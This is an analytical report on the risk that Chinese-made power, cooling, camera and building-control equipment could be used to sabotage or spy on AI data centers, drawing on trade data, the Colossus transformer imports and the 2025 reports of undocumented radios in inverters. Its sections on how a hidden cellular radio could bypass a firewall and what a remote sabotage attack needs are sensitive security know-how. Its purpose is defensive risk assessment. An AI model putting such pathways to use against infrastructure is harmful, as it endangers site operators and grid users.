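# Chinese-made power, cooling, camera and building-management equipment in data centers

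## How an AI data center is powered, cooled, watched and controlled

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of specialized processors for training and running AI models. The term "facility equipment" covers everything that powers, cools, guards or controls the building, including transformers, batteries, pumps, chillers, cameras, door locks and the controllers that run them. It does not include servers or network gear.

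Chinese factories make much of this equipment, or parts that go into it. A hostile supplier, or a state acting through one, might be able to use it to cut a data center's power, damage its hardware, watch the site or reach the computers. Concern grew in 2025, when reports described undocumented radios in Chinese-made batteries and inverters (devices that turn direct current, from solar panels or batteries, into alternating current). Vendor-origin risk is the risk that a product's maker, or a state that can direct the maker, uses the product against its owner. The size of this risk depends first on what each device does in the building and what takes over when the device fails.

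### From the grid to the chip

Small data centers draw electricity from local distribution lines. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says a site that needs more than 100 megawatts (MW), roughly the demand of 100,000 US homes, should connect to the high-voltage transmission grid. At a substation, a large transformer lowers the supply to a medium voltage, which *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for an association of grid engineers, puts at around 11 to 15 kilovolts. Switchgear, made up of heavy switches and circuit breakers, divides the supply among the parts of the site and isolates any section that develops a fault. Backup generators also supply power at this medium voltage. Closer to the servers, smaller transformers lower the voltage again, to between 400 and 600 volts.

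Power next passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery-backed converter that keeps the computers running after a power failure until the generators start. In the most common design, a rectifier turns the incoming alternating current into direct current, and an inverter turns it back into alternating current for the servers. The battery connects to the direct-current link between them. If the grid voltage drops too far, the rectifier shuts down and the battery carries the load without interruption. Many units also have an "eco" mode, which saves energy by sending the current through a bypass instead of converting it twice, but leaves the servers connected directly to the grid.

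UPS batteries are small for the load they carry, so the generators must be running within minutes. Meier and colleagues give typical battery runtimes of one or two minutes at the very large sites that single technology companies run, five minutes at cloud and shared facilities, and 10 to 15 minutes where the customers are financial firms. Most generators burn diesel, though Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, chose natural gas turbines for backup there (Crusoe, 2025). Once generators take over, they usually run for at least 20 to 30 minutes before the site returns to the grid. The switch to backup power is automatic, and neighboring sites with similar settings can switch at the same time. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a transmission fault in Virginia after which several data centers moved to backup power and demand on the grid fell by 1,500 MW.

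Sources disagree about how many AI sites have a UPS for their computers. Meier and colleagues write that training centers typically do without one, because training software regularly saves its progress in a checkpoint and a power cut erases only the work done since the last save. Mohammadi and colleagues treat the UPS as a fundamental part of an AI data center and expect it to run for longer in future. Both may be right about different buildings, since a training run can restart from a checkpoint but chatbot users will not wait for a restart. A site without a UPS has one fewer device to sabotage, but any interruption upstream reaches its computers at once.

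Inside the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, a power supply converts the current to 54 volts direct current, and smaller converters near the chips lower it to the voltage the chips use. Racks could draw more than 500 kilowatts (kW) each by 2030, and designers are moving to 400 or 800 volts of direct current to carry that much power. Some of the new designs also replace the conventional transformer with a solid-state one. A conventional transformer is mostly copper wound around iron and would work much the same without software. A solid-state transformer is a bank of fast electronic switches that cannot run without a controller, so the change will add code to a part of the power chain that used to have very little.

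### From the chip to the outside air

Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat. Fans and air conditioning can remove the heat from a rack in an ordinary data center, which uses about 10 kW. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 AI processors in about the same space and uses over 100 kW, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by the research organization Epoch AI. Air cannot carry heat away fast enough at that density, so these racks need liquid cooling.

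Coolant absorbs heat as it flows through metal plates mounted on the chips. A coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps, a heat exchanger and controls, transfers this heat to a separate water loop and returns the cooled liquid to the racks. The water carries the heat out of the computer halls to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its coils. A water-cooled chiller transfers the heat to another loop, which runs to a tower where some of the water evaporates. Evaporation saves electricity but requires a steady water supply. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) puts average water consumption at 1,800 to 2,900 liters per hour for each megawatt. The Abilene campus recirculates its water in a closed loop instead.

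Pumps and chillers do not always get their power from the UPS. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simplified data center in which the cooling load is connected directly to the grid, whether or not the computers are on the UPS. In this layout, a grid failure stops the cooling until the generators start, while computers on the UPS keep producing heat. Operators can put the pumps on a separate UPS, at extra cost.

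### Cameras, doors and building controls

Pilz and Heim's inventory of a data center also includes cameras, fences, biometric scanners, security doors, fire detectors and a control room. The cameras and door readers show who enters and where they go. They don't keep the computers running, so their misuse would look more like spying than sabotage.

The building-management system is the set of computers and controllers that run the cooling, power monitoring, doors and alarms. It collects temperatures, pressures and electrical readings, shows them to the operators and sends commands back to the equipment. The messages travel over the facility network, which connects the power, cooling, camera and building controls. Ideally, this network is separate from the one that connects the servers, and keeping it separate from the internet is just as important. NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices,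 Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026), a white paper from the body that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, warns that internet-connected control systems at large electricity users open new routes for attack. NERC's security standards do not apply directly to most data centers.

### Firmware, ports and plain metal

Whether someone could turn a device against its owner from a distance depends largely on whether it has firmware, the built-in software that its maker usually writes and updates, and whether it has a network port or radio. The table shows the usual arrangement, but individual products differ, and older ones tend to have fewer electronics. It includes battery energy storage systems, which are large battery installations with their own inverters and controls. Some campuses add them to supply the site or the grid.

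| Equipment | Metal, copper and fluid | Parts with firmware | Usual network link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional transformer | Core, windings, oil | Add-on monitors and voltage controls | Only through the add-ons |
| Switchgear | Conducting bars, breaker contacts | Digital protection relays, meters | Common on newer models |
| Fuses, hand valves, manual switches | The whole device | None | None |
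| UPS | Cabling, manual bypass | Converter controls, battery monitoring | Yes; some accept outside commands |
| Battery energy storage system | Cells, cabling | Inverters, battery-management system (electronics that monitor and protect the cells), site controller | Yes |
| Backup generator | Engine, alternator, fuel tank | Engine and transfer controllers | Usually |
| Coolant distribution unit | Pipes, heat exchanger | Pump and valve controllers | Yes |
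| Chiller | Coils, compressor, refrigerant | Compressor and fan controllers | Yes |
| Camera | Housing, lens | Image processing and networking | Yes, by design |
| Building controllers | Wiring, terminals | Control programs | Yes, by design |

The heaviest and slowest items to replace, such as the transformer, tend to contain the least code, while power converters contain more. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a newer, grid-interactive UPS that helps steady the grid by charging or discharging on request. It has a communication interface, and in one of its normal operating modes, an external command makes it disconnect the site's load completely from the grid and run it from the battery. This capability is a selling point, but its safety depends on who can send the command.

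Settings inside the converter matter as much as commands from outside. Meier and colleagues report on one operator who ran a hall of servers up to full load and then idled them in step. At high load, the operator's 40 UPS units began to oscillate, which disturbed the building's own supply. Lowering the gain in a rectifier control circuit, which makes the circuit react less strongly, fixed the problem. The cause was a badly chosen control value and not an attack, but an investigator could not have told from the oscillation alone whether the value was a mistake or deliberate.

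### A reference site with 100 MW of computing

To make claims about damage easier to compare, this report uses a hypothetical data center, the "reference site", whose computing equipment draws 100 MW at full load. It has a UPS for the computers and backup generators for the whole site.

The reference site's connection must exceed 100 MW because cooling, lighting and conversion losses add to the computing load. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a facility's peak demand is 1.2 times its computing load at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere, so the site needs 120 to 140 MW. Its UPS batteries must deliver about 3.3 megawatt-hours to power the computers alone for two minutes.

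The number of processors depends on their generation. Pilz and Heim start from a server that holds eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers. The reference site could then hold

100,000 kW ÷ (1.275 kW × 1.14) ≈ 69,000 chips,

or 70,000 in round numbers. Newer chips draw more power each and do more work. Crusoe designed each Abilene building for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200-generation processors, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the first building a computing load of 103 MW and the computing power of about 127,000 H100s. At that ratio the reference site would hold some 48,500 of the newer chips, in about 670 racks.

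Epoch AI's cost model gives $38 billion per gigawatt of computing load, or $3.8 billion for the reference site, with $2.6 billion for servers and networking and $1.2 billion for the building, land, power and cooling. All the facility equipment comes out of that smaller sum, so a fairly cheap pump or controller can idle hardware worth many times its price. These figures are rough. Epoch AI's estimate of $3.9 billion for the first Abilene building applies the same cost model to 103 MW, so it does not independently confirm them. The estimate of total power has better support. Epoch AI compared six values, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, for each Abilene building and settled on 147 MW, slightly more than the 1.4 multiplier would give.

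### What "risk from Chinese equipment" can mean

People use the phrase for at least five different things, and evidence for one of them is seldom evidence for another.

The most alarming risk is a harmful function that the maker builds in deliberately, such as firmware that responds to a command not listed in the manual. It is also the hardest to prove, because engineers often leave test features and unused parts in products. Finding an undocumented function therefore does not show why it is there.

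Somebody other than the maker could also add a part in transit. Equipment from any country passes through ports and warehouses, so a buyer can infer very little about this risk from the brand. Inspection on arrival addresses the risk, which a ban on Chinese brands would mostly leave in place.

A manufacturer may not need a secret function if it already has legitimate access to the equipment. Manufacturers of power and cooling equipment issue firmware updates, and some keep a remote connection for maintenance. A manufacturer under orders from its government could use access the customer had approved to send a harmful update. Inspecting the device on arrival would not detect the harmful code, because it would not have been installed yet.

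Anyone who discovers an ordinary flaw, such as a programming error or a weak default password, can exploit it, including criminals and states with no ties to China. Equipment from every country has such flaws, and those found in a Chinese product are better evidence of the quality of its software than of its maker's intentions.

The remaining danger, which involves no tampering, is that a supplier or its government could refuse to sell spare parts, stop issuing updates or withdraw its technicians. The table above is no reassurance against this, because even a transformer with no code needs a replacement when it fails.

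In the strict sense, vendor-origin risk includes functions built into the product, misuse of a service channel and deliberate cut-offs. Tampering in transit and ordinary flaws are also real problems, but a buyer would still have them after removing every Chinese product from the building.

### Three conditions for a sabotage claim

An attacker could sabotage a data center through a piece of facility equipment only if the equipment is present at the site, the attacker can reach it, and misusing it would do harm that other protections would not stop.

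A high Chinese share of the world market for a device makes it more likely that a given data center has a Chinese-made one, but does not prove that it does. It also matters which part of a product is Chinese-made. A Chinese controller might give an attacker something to exploit even inside a European cabinet, while a Chinese steel enclosure around a European controller does not.

An attacker can reach the equipment through the facility network, a maker's service connection, a hidden radio or a technician with a laptop. A function set to act on a certain date needs no contact after delivery, but the attacker cannot later change the date or cancel the action.

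Alarming accounts most often skip the third condition. If one UPS at the reference site stops passing power to its servers and the site has spares, the other units pick up the load. But if every unit is the same model and they all stop together, the servers lose power. The generators cannot help until staff switch to a bypass, because their power has to pass through the same units. A training run then loses the work since its last checkpoint, and customers lose their service until the bypass is in place. Lasting damage is harder to cause, because the attacker also has to defeat hardwired protection, meaning relays, fuses, valves and switches that act on a physical limit, such as too much current or pressure, whatever the firmware commands.

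## How much of the equipment is made in China

China dominates world production of some facility equipment. *Role as transformer producer enhanced* (Zheng, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that China has about 60% of the world's transformer production capacity. Canary Media, an energy news site, puts China's share of the world's lithium-ion battery cells at roughly 80%. China's share of US imports is much lower for large transformers and switchgear. The main studies of US trade give no separate figure for several other kinds of equipment.

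Most of the numbers come from three analyses. *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026), by the Norwegian research firm Rystad Energy, has the most recent ones. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, uses US Census data for 2020 to 2025. The Coalition lobbies for tariffs, so it has a reason to stress dependence on imports. *Power Surge* (2025) is a chapter from the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress.

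| Equipment | China's share of US imports | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 3% by value | 12 months to June 2026 | Rystad Energy |
| Transformers and power converters | 10% by value | 2025 | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| High-voltage transformers | 10% | 2024 | USCC |
| Low-voltage transformers | 54% | 2024 | USCC |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | Under 1% by value | 12 months to June 2026 | Rystad Energy |
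| Switchgear | 6% by value | 2025 | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| Inverters | 29% | 2024 | USCC |
| Rectifiers | 33% | 2024 | USCC |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 50% by value | 12 months to June 2026 | Rystad Energy |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 59% by value | 2025 | Coalition for a Prosperous America |
| Lithium-ion batteries, except for electric vehicles | 61% | 2024 | USCC |

These are shares of imports, so they leave out equipment from US factories. If a buyer gets half its transformers from US factories and imports the rest, a 3% Chinese share of imports is 1.5% of its purchases.

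### Why the transformer figures disagree

The transformer figures range from 3% to 54% mainly because they cover different goods. The Coalition for a Prosperous America counts everything under tariff heading 8504 as "transformers", but the heading also includes power converters, from phone chargers to UPS units. Rystad Energy does not list its tariff codes, but the leading suppliers in its count suggest that it covers a narrower category. South Korea, Mexico and Canada together sold the US 48% of the transformers Rystad counted, whereas the top four suppliers in the Coalition's count are Mexico, China, Thailand and Japan.

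Transformer size explains much of the rest. USCC found that China supplied more than half of low-voltage transformer imports in 2024 but only a tenth of high-voltage ones, up from 3% in 2020. A data center needs both kinds. The reference site could draw its 120 to 140 MW from the grid through two or three large transformers, but it would need about 50 smaller ones, at 2.5 MW each, to feed the servers and cooling. A share by value gives most weight to the few expensive units, so China's share can be low even if most of the transformers on a site are Chinese.

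The number of units looks more alarming. US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by Bloomberg (2026).

This count is compatible with a small share by value. Imports from China under heading 8504 totaled $3.6 billion in 2025. Even if all of that had been spent on the 8,000 transformers, they would have averaged $450,000 each, and the true average must be lower because the heading covers many other products. A large substation transformer usually costs millions, so most of the 8,000 were probably medium-sized units of the kind that stand beside a computer hall, despite the label "high-power".

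The market also grew quickly enough for China to sell more transformers while its share fell. US imports under heading 8504, which covers transformers, chargers and other converters, rose from $16.1 billion in 2020 to $35.4 billion in 2025, while the Chinese share dropped from 27% to 10%. Chinese sales under the heading fell from about $4.3 billion to $3.6 billion, but a drop in sales of chargers and other converters could have offset the growth in transformers.

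Tom's Hardware also cites a figure of nearly 30% for "certain transformer and switchgear categories", which it does not name. The figure may well be right for a narrow group of products, but the 6% for switchgear in general and the 3% for transformers better represent the market as a whole.

### Chinese goods from third countries

Some Chinese equipment may reach the US through other countries. The Coalition for a Prosperous America reports that between 2020 and 2025, Chinese exports to Vietnam under the customs heading for transformers grew by $1.5 billion, while US imports from Vietnam under the same heading grew by $1.4 billion. The group treats this as a sign that sellers are sending Chinese goods through Vietnam to avoid US tariffs.

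The match is weak evidence about transformers. Vietnam assembles phones and computers, and the heading includes their chargers and power supplies, so both flows could have grown with its electronics industry. Thailand's exports to the US grew by $2.5 billion, while Chinese shipments to Thailand grew by $1.1 billion, which suggests that Thai factories added much of the export growth.

Mexican switchgear looks much less like rerouted Chinese goods. Mexico exported $41.5 billion of switchgear to the US over the whole period and imported only $0.46 billion from China. But these figures cover only finished switchgear. Mexican factories could still be using Chinese relays or meters, which are imported under other tariff codes.

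### Why data centers buy Chinese transformers

National averages may understate the Chinese share at data centers. Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Boucher says electric utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since an earlier federal ban, while data centers have bought Chinese units to get equipment sooner (*US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*, 2026).

The bank Morgan Stanley had described the same split a year earlier. *Chinese transformer exports to US data centers surge, Morgan Stanley reports* (2025) gives the bank's view that these exports go mainly to data centers, where shortages are worst and security concerns are less prominent than on the grid. One Chinese maker, JST, reportedly won about $100 million of orders for US AI data centers in 2025 and expected to double that in 2026. Neither analysis gives China's share of data center purchases alone.

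Morgan Stanley and Wood Mackenzie also differ on which transformers data centers are buying. Morgan Stanley describes exports of low- and medium-voltage equipment, while Wood Mackenzie says the demand is for units above 100 megavolt-amperes, each large enough to carry most of the reference site's load. Makers outside China are also winning orders for the largest units. Rystad Energy reports that in September 2026 South Korea's Hyosung signed contracts for ultra-high-voltage transformers with two of the biggest US cloud companies.

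Buyers turn to Chinese suppliers mostly for speed. A high-power transformer took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take as long as five years, while AI companies want to finish a data center in under 18 months. Wood Mackenzie estimates that supply in 2026 falls short of demand by 15% for power transformers and 8% for substations. Chinese makers deliver faster and charge 20 to 30% less, according to an AI-generated summary published with Caixin's *China’s Power-Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). The Coalition for a Prosperous America reports that when a group of US utility executives visited a Chinese transformer factory in January 2026, about half the units on the floor were for American customers, so at least some utilities evidently still buy from China.

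Shortages are also holding up construction. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that almost half of the US data centers planned for the year would probably be delayed or canceled, citing a lack of transformers, switchgear and batteries as one big reason. Developers had planned to open 12 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, but the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that only a third of it was under construction. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data center's cost, but one late item can keep the building from opening. For its Abilene campus, Crusoe ordered equipment early and, as a stopgap, refurbished transformers from closed power plants.

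A ban on Chinese transformers would lengthen these waits unless other factories expanded first. So would a Chinese decision to stop selling them.

When Bloomberg asked data center companies where they bought their equipment, most declined to comment, including Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Because few companies discuss their suppliers, outsiders have to search shipping documents, which is how the best-known case was discovered.

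### The transformers at Colossus

Colossus is a large data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Journalists searched a commercial database of US customs records and found at least eight shipments of transformers from China to CTC Property LLC, the xAI affiliate that manages the site. Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware* puts the total at 2,218 metric tons in 1,069 packages. The records describe three-phase transformers filled with mineral oil, some able to handle more than 10,000 kilovolt-amperes (kVA), roughly 10 MW, and others between 650 and 10,000 kVA. xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

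The records are good evidence that xAI's affiliate imported Chinese transformers in bulk. Bills of lading, which carriers issue for cargo, name the importer and describe the goods and their weight. They are much stronger evidence than China's share of the market, because they connect a particular site to particular equipment.

They do not show how many transformers xAI bought. The average package weighs about 2.1 tons, while a single oil-filled transformer rated above 10,000 kVA normally weighs well over ten tons, so many packages probably held small units or accessories such as radiators. The total also doesn't show how much of the site's electricity passes through Chinese equipment, because the company bought other transformers from Hyosung's US business, and some of the Chinese ones may be spares or still in storage.

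The tonnage is also a poor measure of the security risk. That risk depends on whether the transformers came with add-on monitors or voltage controls, who made those parts, and whether xAI connected them to a network. Oligarch Watch does not name the manufacturer or describe any electronics. Its account shows that Chinese transformers were delivered to the operator of a major AI site, but not that anyone could use them against it.

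xAI may not be unusual. Its affiliate imported the transformers directly, so its name was on the documents. If a developer buys the same equipment through a contractor or distributor, that firm may appear as the importer instead, and a search for the developer's name would find nothing.

### Batteries

The Coalition for a Prosperous America found that China's share of US lithium-ion battery imports by value rose from 44% in 2020 to 71% in 2023, then fell to 69% in 2024 and 59% in 2025. Rystad Energy's figure of 50% for the year to June 2026 is consistent with that decline. South Korea supplied 15% and Japan 13% over the same twelve months, so neither could easily replace China. Tariffs probably explain part of the fall. In January 2026, the US raised one duty on Chinese batteries for uses other than electric vehicles from 7.5% to 25%.

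A falling import share can overstate how much US dependence on China has fallen. US factories could assemble about 70 gigawatt-hours of energy storage systems a year by early 2026, up from 7 in 2023, but about two-thirds of the storage cells installed in the US in 2025 were still imported. Most large storage systems use lithium iron phosphate cells, and Chinese factories make more than 98% of these cells. Ford is converting a battery plant in Kentucky to make them with technology licensed from CATL, the largest Chinese battery maker. Customs would not count a cell from Kentucky as an import, even though its design and some of its materials came from China.

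Lithium-ion imports are also a poor measure of where most UPS batteries come from, because lead-acid batteries meet roughly 90% of US demand for UPS batteries, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America. That figure includes offices and other small users, and large AI sites may differ. China's high share of lithium-ion imports matters more for the battery energy storage systems that some campuses install beside the building.

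Lead-acid batteries still depend on Chinese supply because they need antimony, which China stopped selling to the US in 2024. China has also cut off individual companies. USCC reports that in October 2024 China blocked battery deliveries to Skydio, a US drone maker that sells to Taiwan's fire agency. Buying from a Japanese company did not protect Skydio, because the batteries came from that company's Chinese subsidiary. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone instead of three.

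### UPS units, cooling, cameras and building controls

None of the three trade analyses counts UPS units separately, so they can't be used to check claims that Chinese units are common in US data centers. US customs has classified UPS units among the power converters in heading 8504, and the total for that group also includes much smaller devices. USCC's figures for inverters and rectifiers are the closest substitute, because a UPS contains both. China's share of US rectifier imports fell from 55% in 2020 to 33% in 2024. Its share of inverter imports fell from 49% to 19% in 2023 and then rose to 29%. Many of these devices were for solar farms, factories or consumer goods, so neither figure is an estimate for UPS units.

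Even a better count of imports would not show how many UPS units in US data centers are Chinese brands. Huawei, Kehua and Kstar are Chinese companies that sell UPS units under their own names, but trade statistics list units by country of origin. They would list a Western company's unit as Chinese if it was assembled in China, and a Huawei unit as Mexican if a factory in Mexico did enough of the work. Counting Chinese-brand units would require sales records by brand or an inventory of the sites.

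Chinese brands are probably more common outside the US. Caixin puts China's exports of power equipment at $37.4 billion in 2025, up 26% from the year before. The US was still the largest customer, but its share fell from 8.3% to 6.3%, while sales to Saudi Arabia, Australia, Germany and several other countries grew. These totals include far more than UPS units, but they are a reason not to assume that Chinese brands' share of the world market holds in American data centers. McGuireWoods' *Executive Order Expands Scrutiny of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment* notes that an executive order of August 2026 covers certain UPS systems. The order shows official concern about these systems, but not how many are Chinese.

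The Coalition for a Prosperous America groups cooling systems with servers, chips, network gear and cables, and finds that China's share of the group fell from more than 40% in 2020 to single digits in 2025. The group was worth nearly $580 billion, including $253 billion of servers, so China could supply half of all imported coolant distribution units without noticeably changing its share of the total. The low share for the group is therefore not evidence that the cooling equipment comes from elsewhere.

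These studies don't list cameras and building controllers separately either. USCC reports on broader categories that partly cover them. It says that more than 90% of power electronics, battery technology, control components and electronic sensors contain at least one critical Chinese part, and that at least 70% are entirely Chinese-made. The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the commission's own finding that China supplied about 30% of US inverter and rectifier imports, though it may describe world production. The 90% figure is more plausible, since a controller from any country is likely to contain components from many factories, but a "critical" part could be anything from a processor to a capacitor.

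### Four meanings of "Chinese-made"

A product can be Chinese because it was assembled in China, contains Chinese parts, carries a Chinese-owned brand, or runs firmware that someone in China controls. A product may be Chinese in only one of these ways, and each creates different opportunities for tampering.

Customs statistics record the country of origin, which is usually the country where the last substantial manufacturing took place. The assembly plant matters because its staff could fit an extra component or load altered firmware before the product ships. A Western company that uses a Chinese factory can reduce this risk by inspecting samples and loading the firmware itself. A customer who knows only the brand cannot tell whether the company does either.

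Chinese parts can be used to gain access to equipment only if they contain electronics. Many products also depend on China for raw materials. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, puts China's share of world refining at 48% for copper, 90% for rare earths and 93% for graphite. Those shares give the Chinese government power over supply and prices, but don't let it control a finished machine.

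Ownership matters because a government can put pressure on a company wherever its factories are. Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump’s bulk power executive order* reports that the order does not make clear how it treats Chinese manufacturers with operations in other countries. Rystad Energy warns that a broad definition could also cover plants in South Korea or Mexico that use Chinese capital or components. A Chinese owner might be able to demand changes at such a plant, while a minority investor might have no say over the product.

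For sabotage after delivery, control of the firmware matters most, because an update can arrive years after any inspection. Canary Media describes developers responding by buying "dumb" battery hardware from abroad and the controls from US suppliers. This helps only if the imported hardware has no hidden controller or radio. In *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (Walton, 2026), equipment makers complain that the origin of software can also be hard to establish. Programmers in several countries may contribute to the same product.

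China's share of imports is a poor guide to the risk of tampering. It includes Chinese transformers with no electronics, which can't receive commands, but not battery systems assembled in Texas, even if a company in China writes the firmware for their inverters and can update it remotely.

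## The undocumented radios reported in inverters and batteries

On May 14, 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found communication devices not listed in the products' documents in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. The US Department of Energy has since inspected about 30 inverters. Two did not match their documents, but the department found no definitive evidence that anyone had planted a malicious radio. Its reported findings do not cover batteries, which is where a Reuters source had said the cellular radios were.

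### What Reuters reported

Reuters relied on two unnamed people. They said the discoveries came from US experts who take apart grid equipment to look for security problems. Only one of them mentioned batteries, saying that over the previous nine months the experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The report, which the South African site TechCentral republished, does not say what kind of devices the inverters contained.

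The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not establish how many products the experts had examined, so the report does not show how common the radios are. It also gives no model numbers and does not explain what the parts were for. One source told Reuters that the devices amounted to a built-in way to destroy the grid, but the report describes no case of anyone using one to collect data or send a command.

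It is also hard to guess which brands were involved. Huawei was the world's largest inverter supplier in 2022, with 29% of shipments, but it left the US inverter market in 2019.

Others stated the claim more firmly as they repeated it. A letter to the Commerce Department from the Office of Rep. Fulcher (2025) says Reuters had "revealed" the devices, treating their existence as fact. The Washington Post's *Chinese-made solar inverters could be weaponized against U.S., experts say* reports that 52 Republican lawmakers cited the Reuters story when they asked the Commerce Secretary to restrict imports of Chinese inverters. In 2026 the energy news site Electrek wrote that experts had found cellular radios inside inverters, although the Reuters source had mentioned them only in batteries.

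### How a hidden radio gets past a firewall

A firewall checks traffic between networks and blocks whatever its rules do not allow. Utilities typically put one between their inverters and the internet so that the inverters cannot communicate directly with China. But an inverter with its own cellular radio can send data and receive commands over a phone company's network, which connects to the internet. This traffic does not pass through the site's own network, so the firewall cannot block it.

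A radio cannot do this alone. Before someone far away could use it to switch off an inverter or change its settings, several other things would have to be in place:

1. **Power and a signal.** The radio needs electricity, an antenna and a phone mast within range. Metal cabinets and thick concrete walls weaken the signal, so a radio deep inside a building may not work at all.
2. **A live subscription.** Phone networks carry data only for a SIM card, or its built-in electronic equivalent, with an active account. Somebody has to keep paying for the account as long as the radio is meant to stay reachable.
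3. **A way to contact the radio.** Phone companies usually stop strangers on the internet from opening a connection to a modem. The modem therefore normally has to contact a server first and collect its instructions there.
4. **A link to the control processor.** The radio must connect to the processor that runs the inverter. A radio wired only to a temperature logger could leak temperatures but could not stop the machine.
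5. **Firmware that accepts commands.** The inverter's own software has to act on what arrives over that link. Some modems only send readings out.

Even then, hardwired protection could limit the damage. The Reuters report gives no details on these points, but an investigator with the device could check most of them and find out whether the radio is an unused chip or a working remote control.

A cellular radio also leaves traces. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog pointed out that one in the US has to use an American phone network, whose operator could tell that it was making contact even without knowing with whom. This makes it a poor choice for a saboteur who wants to stay hidden for years. A radio that stayed off until a set date would leave no such trace before then, but nobody could reach it during that time.

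Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios need no subscription and leave no records with a phone company, but their range is short. Another commenter on the same blog put the reliable range of Bluetooth and similar radios near the ground at 25 to 100 feet. An attacker would need to be near the inverter or control another device close to it. If the inverters in the Reuters report contained only short-range radios, nobody in China could have used them directly.

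### Innocent explanations

Manufacturers often save money by fitting the same circuit board to several products. If one model needs a radio, the others may contain it too, switched off and missing from the manual. Many cheap chips also combine a processor and a radio, so an engineer who wants only the processor gets both. The Energy Department's analysis supports this kind of explanation. The department noted that a product's documents often list only its activated communication features, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026).

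A cellular radio in a battery could also be a service modem. Failing cells can catch fire, and a warranty claim may depend on how the owner charged the battery, so a manufacturer has reasons to collect readings throughout the battery's life. A separate modem lets it do so without relying on the customer's network. In its analysis, the department mentions warranty and safety as reasons for a manufacturer to keep access, and says that contracts often set out the terms.

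Sometimes the documents are simply incomplete. A company may buy the communication module from another firm and know little about what it does. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, warns in a project description that an inverter may communicate with its manufacturer, a vendor or some other company through features its owner cannot see.

An undocumented radio can be a security risk even if the manufacturer installed it for an innocent reason. A modem meant for servicing gives the manufacturer another way to access the equipment, which a government could order it to misuse, and owners cannot block a connection they don't know about. An Energy Department spokesman told Reuters in 2025 that manufacturers were often poor at disclosing what their products could do, and that buyers needed to know about undisclosed functions even though these might have no malicious purpose.

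### Reactions to the report

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. His criticism is fair. The sources had reason to stay anonymous, but they could have described one device, or said whether it had a SIM card, without revealing who they were. But an official who speaks without permission may well leave things out, so the gaps do not show that the story is false. The trade publication pv magazine India said it could not verify the report.

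Mike Rogers, a former director of the US National Security Agency, told Reuters that China sees value in being able to disrupt Western infrastructure. His comment includes no information about the devices. In the reply Reuters printed, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to stretching the idea of national security and smearing China's achievements in infrastructure, but neither confirmed nor denied that the devices exist.

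The solar industry took the report seriously, though some who commented had a commercial interest in it. Abigail Ross Hopper, head of the US Solar Energy Industries Association, called it a serious issue and another reason for Congress to keep tax credits for American factories, according to PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025). The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese suppliers, asked the European Commission to examine the risk of sabotage and said more than 200 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity depends on Chinese inverters.

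Two weeks before the Reuters story, a report by the consultancy DNV for another trade body, SolarPower Europe, estimated that an attacker who controlled 3 GW of inverters could cause serious problems for Europe's power system. That is only 1.5% of the capacity the Council attributes to Chinese inverters. Many inverters already have an ordinary internet connection through which their makers send updates, and one European manufacturer told PV Tech that inverter companies could switch off the grid if they wanted to. If so, a Chinese manufacturer with that access would gain little from a hidden radio, except at sites whose firewalls blocked the ordinary connection.

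### What the Energy Department found

The department's national laboratories inspected about 30 inverters in response to the press coverage. The department shared the results with companies in the energy industry but did not publish them, so the public knows of them only through journalists who saw the report. Nichola Groom of Reuters dates the report January 20, 2026. In two of the inverters, the laboratories observed communications that differed from the official documents. The department judged both differences unintentional and harmless.

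The result supports the original story's claim that an inverter's documents can be wrong about how it communicates, and counts against its claim that Chinese manufacturers were secretly planting radios in their inverters. But neither news account specifies which models the laboratories tested, whether the two exceptions had an extra radio or lacked one, or whether the sample included the inverters the anonymous sources described.

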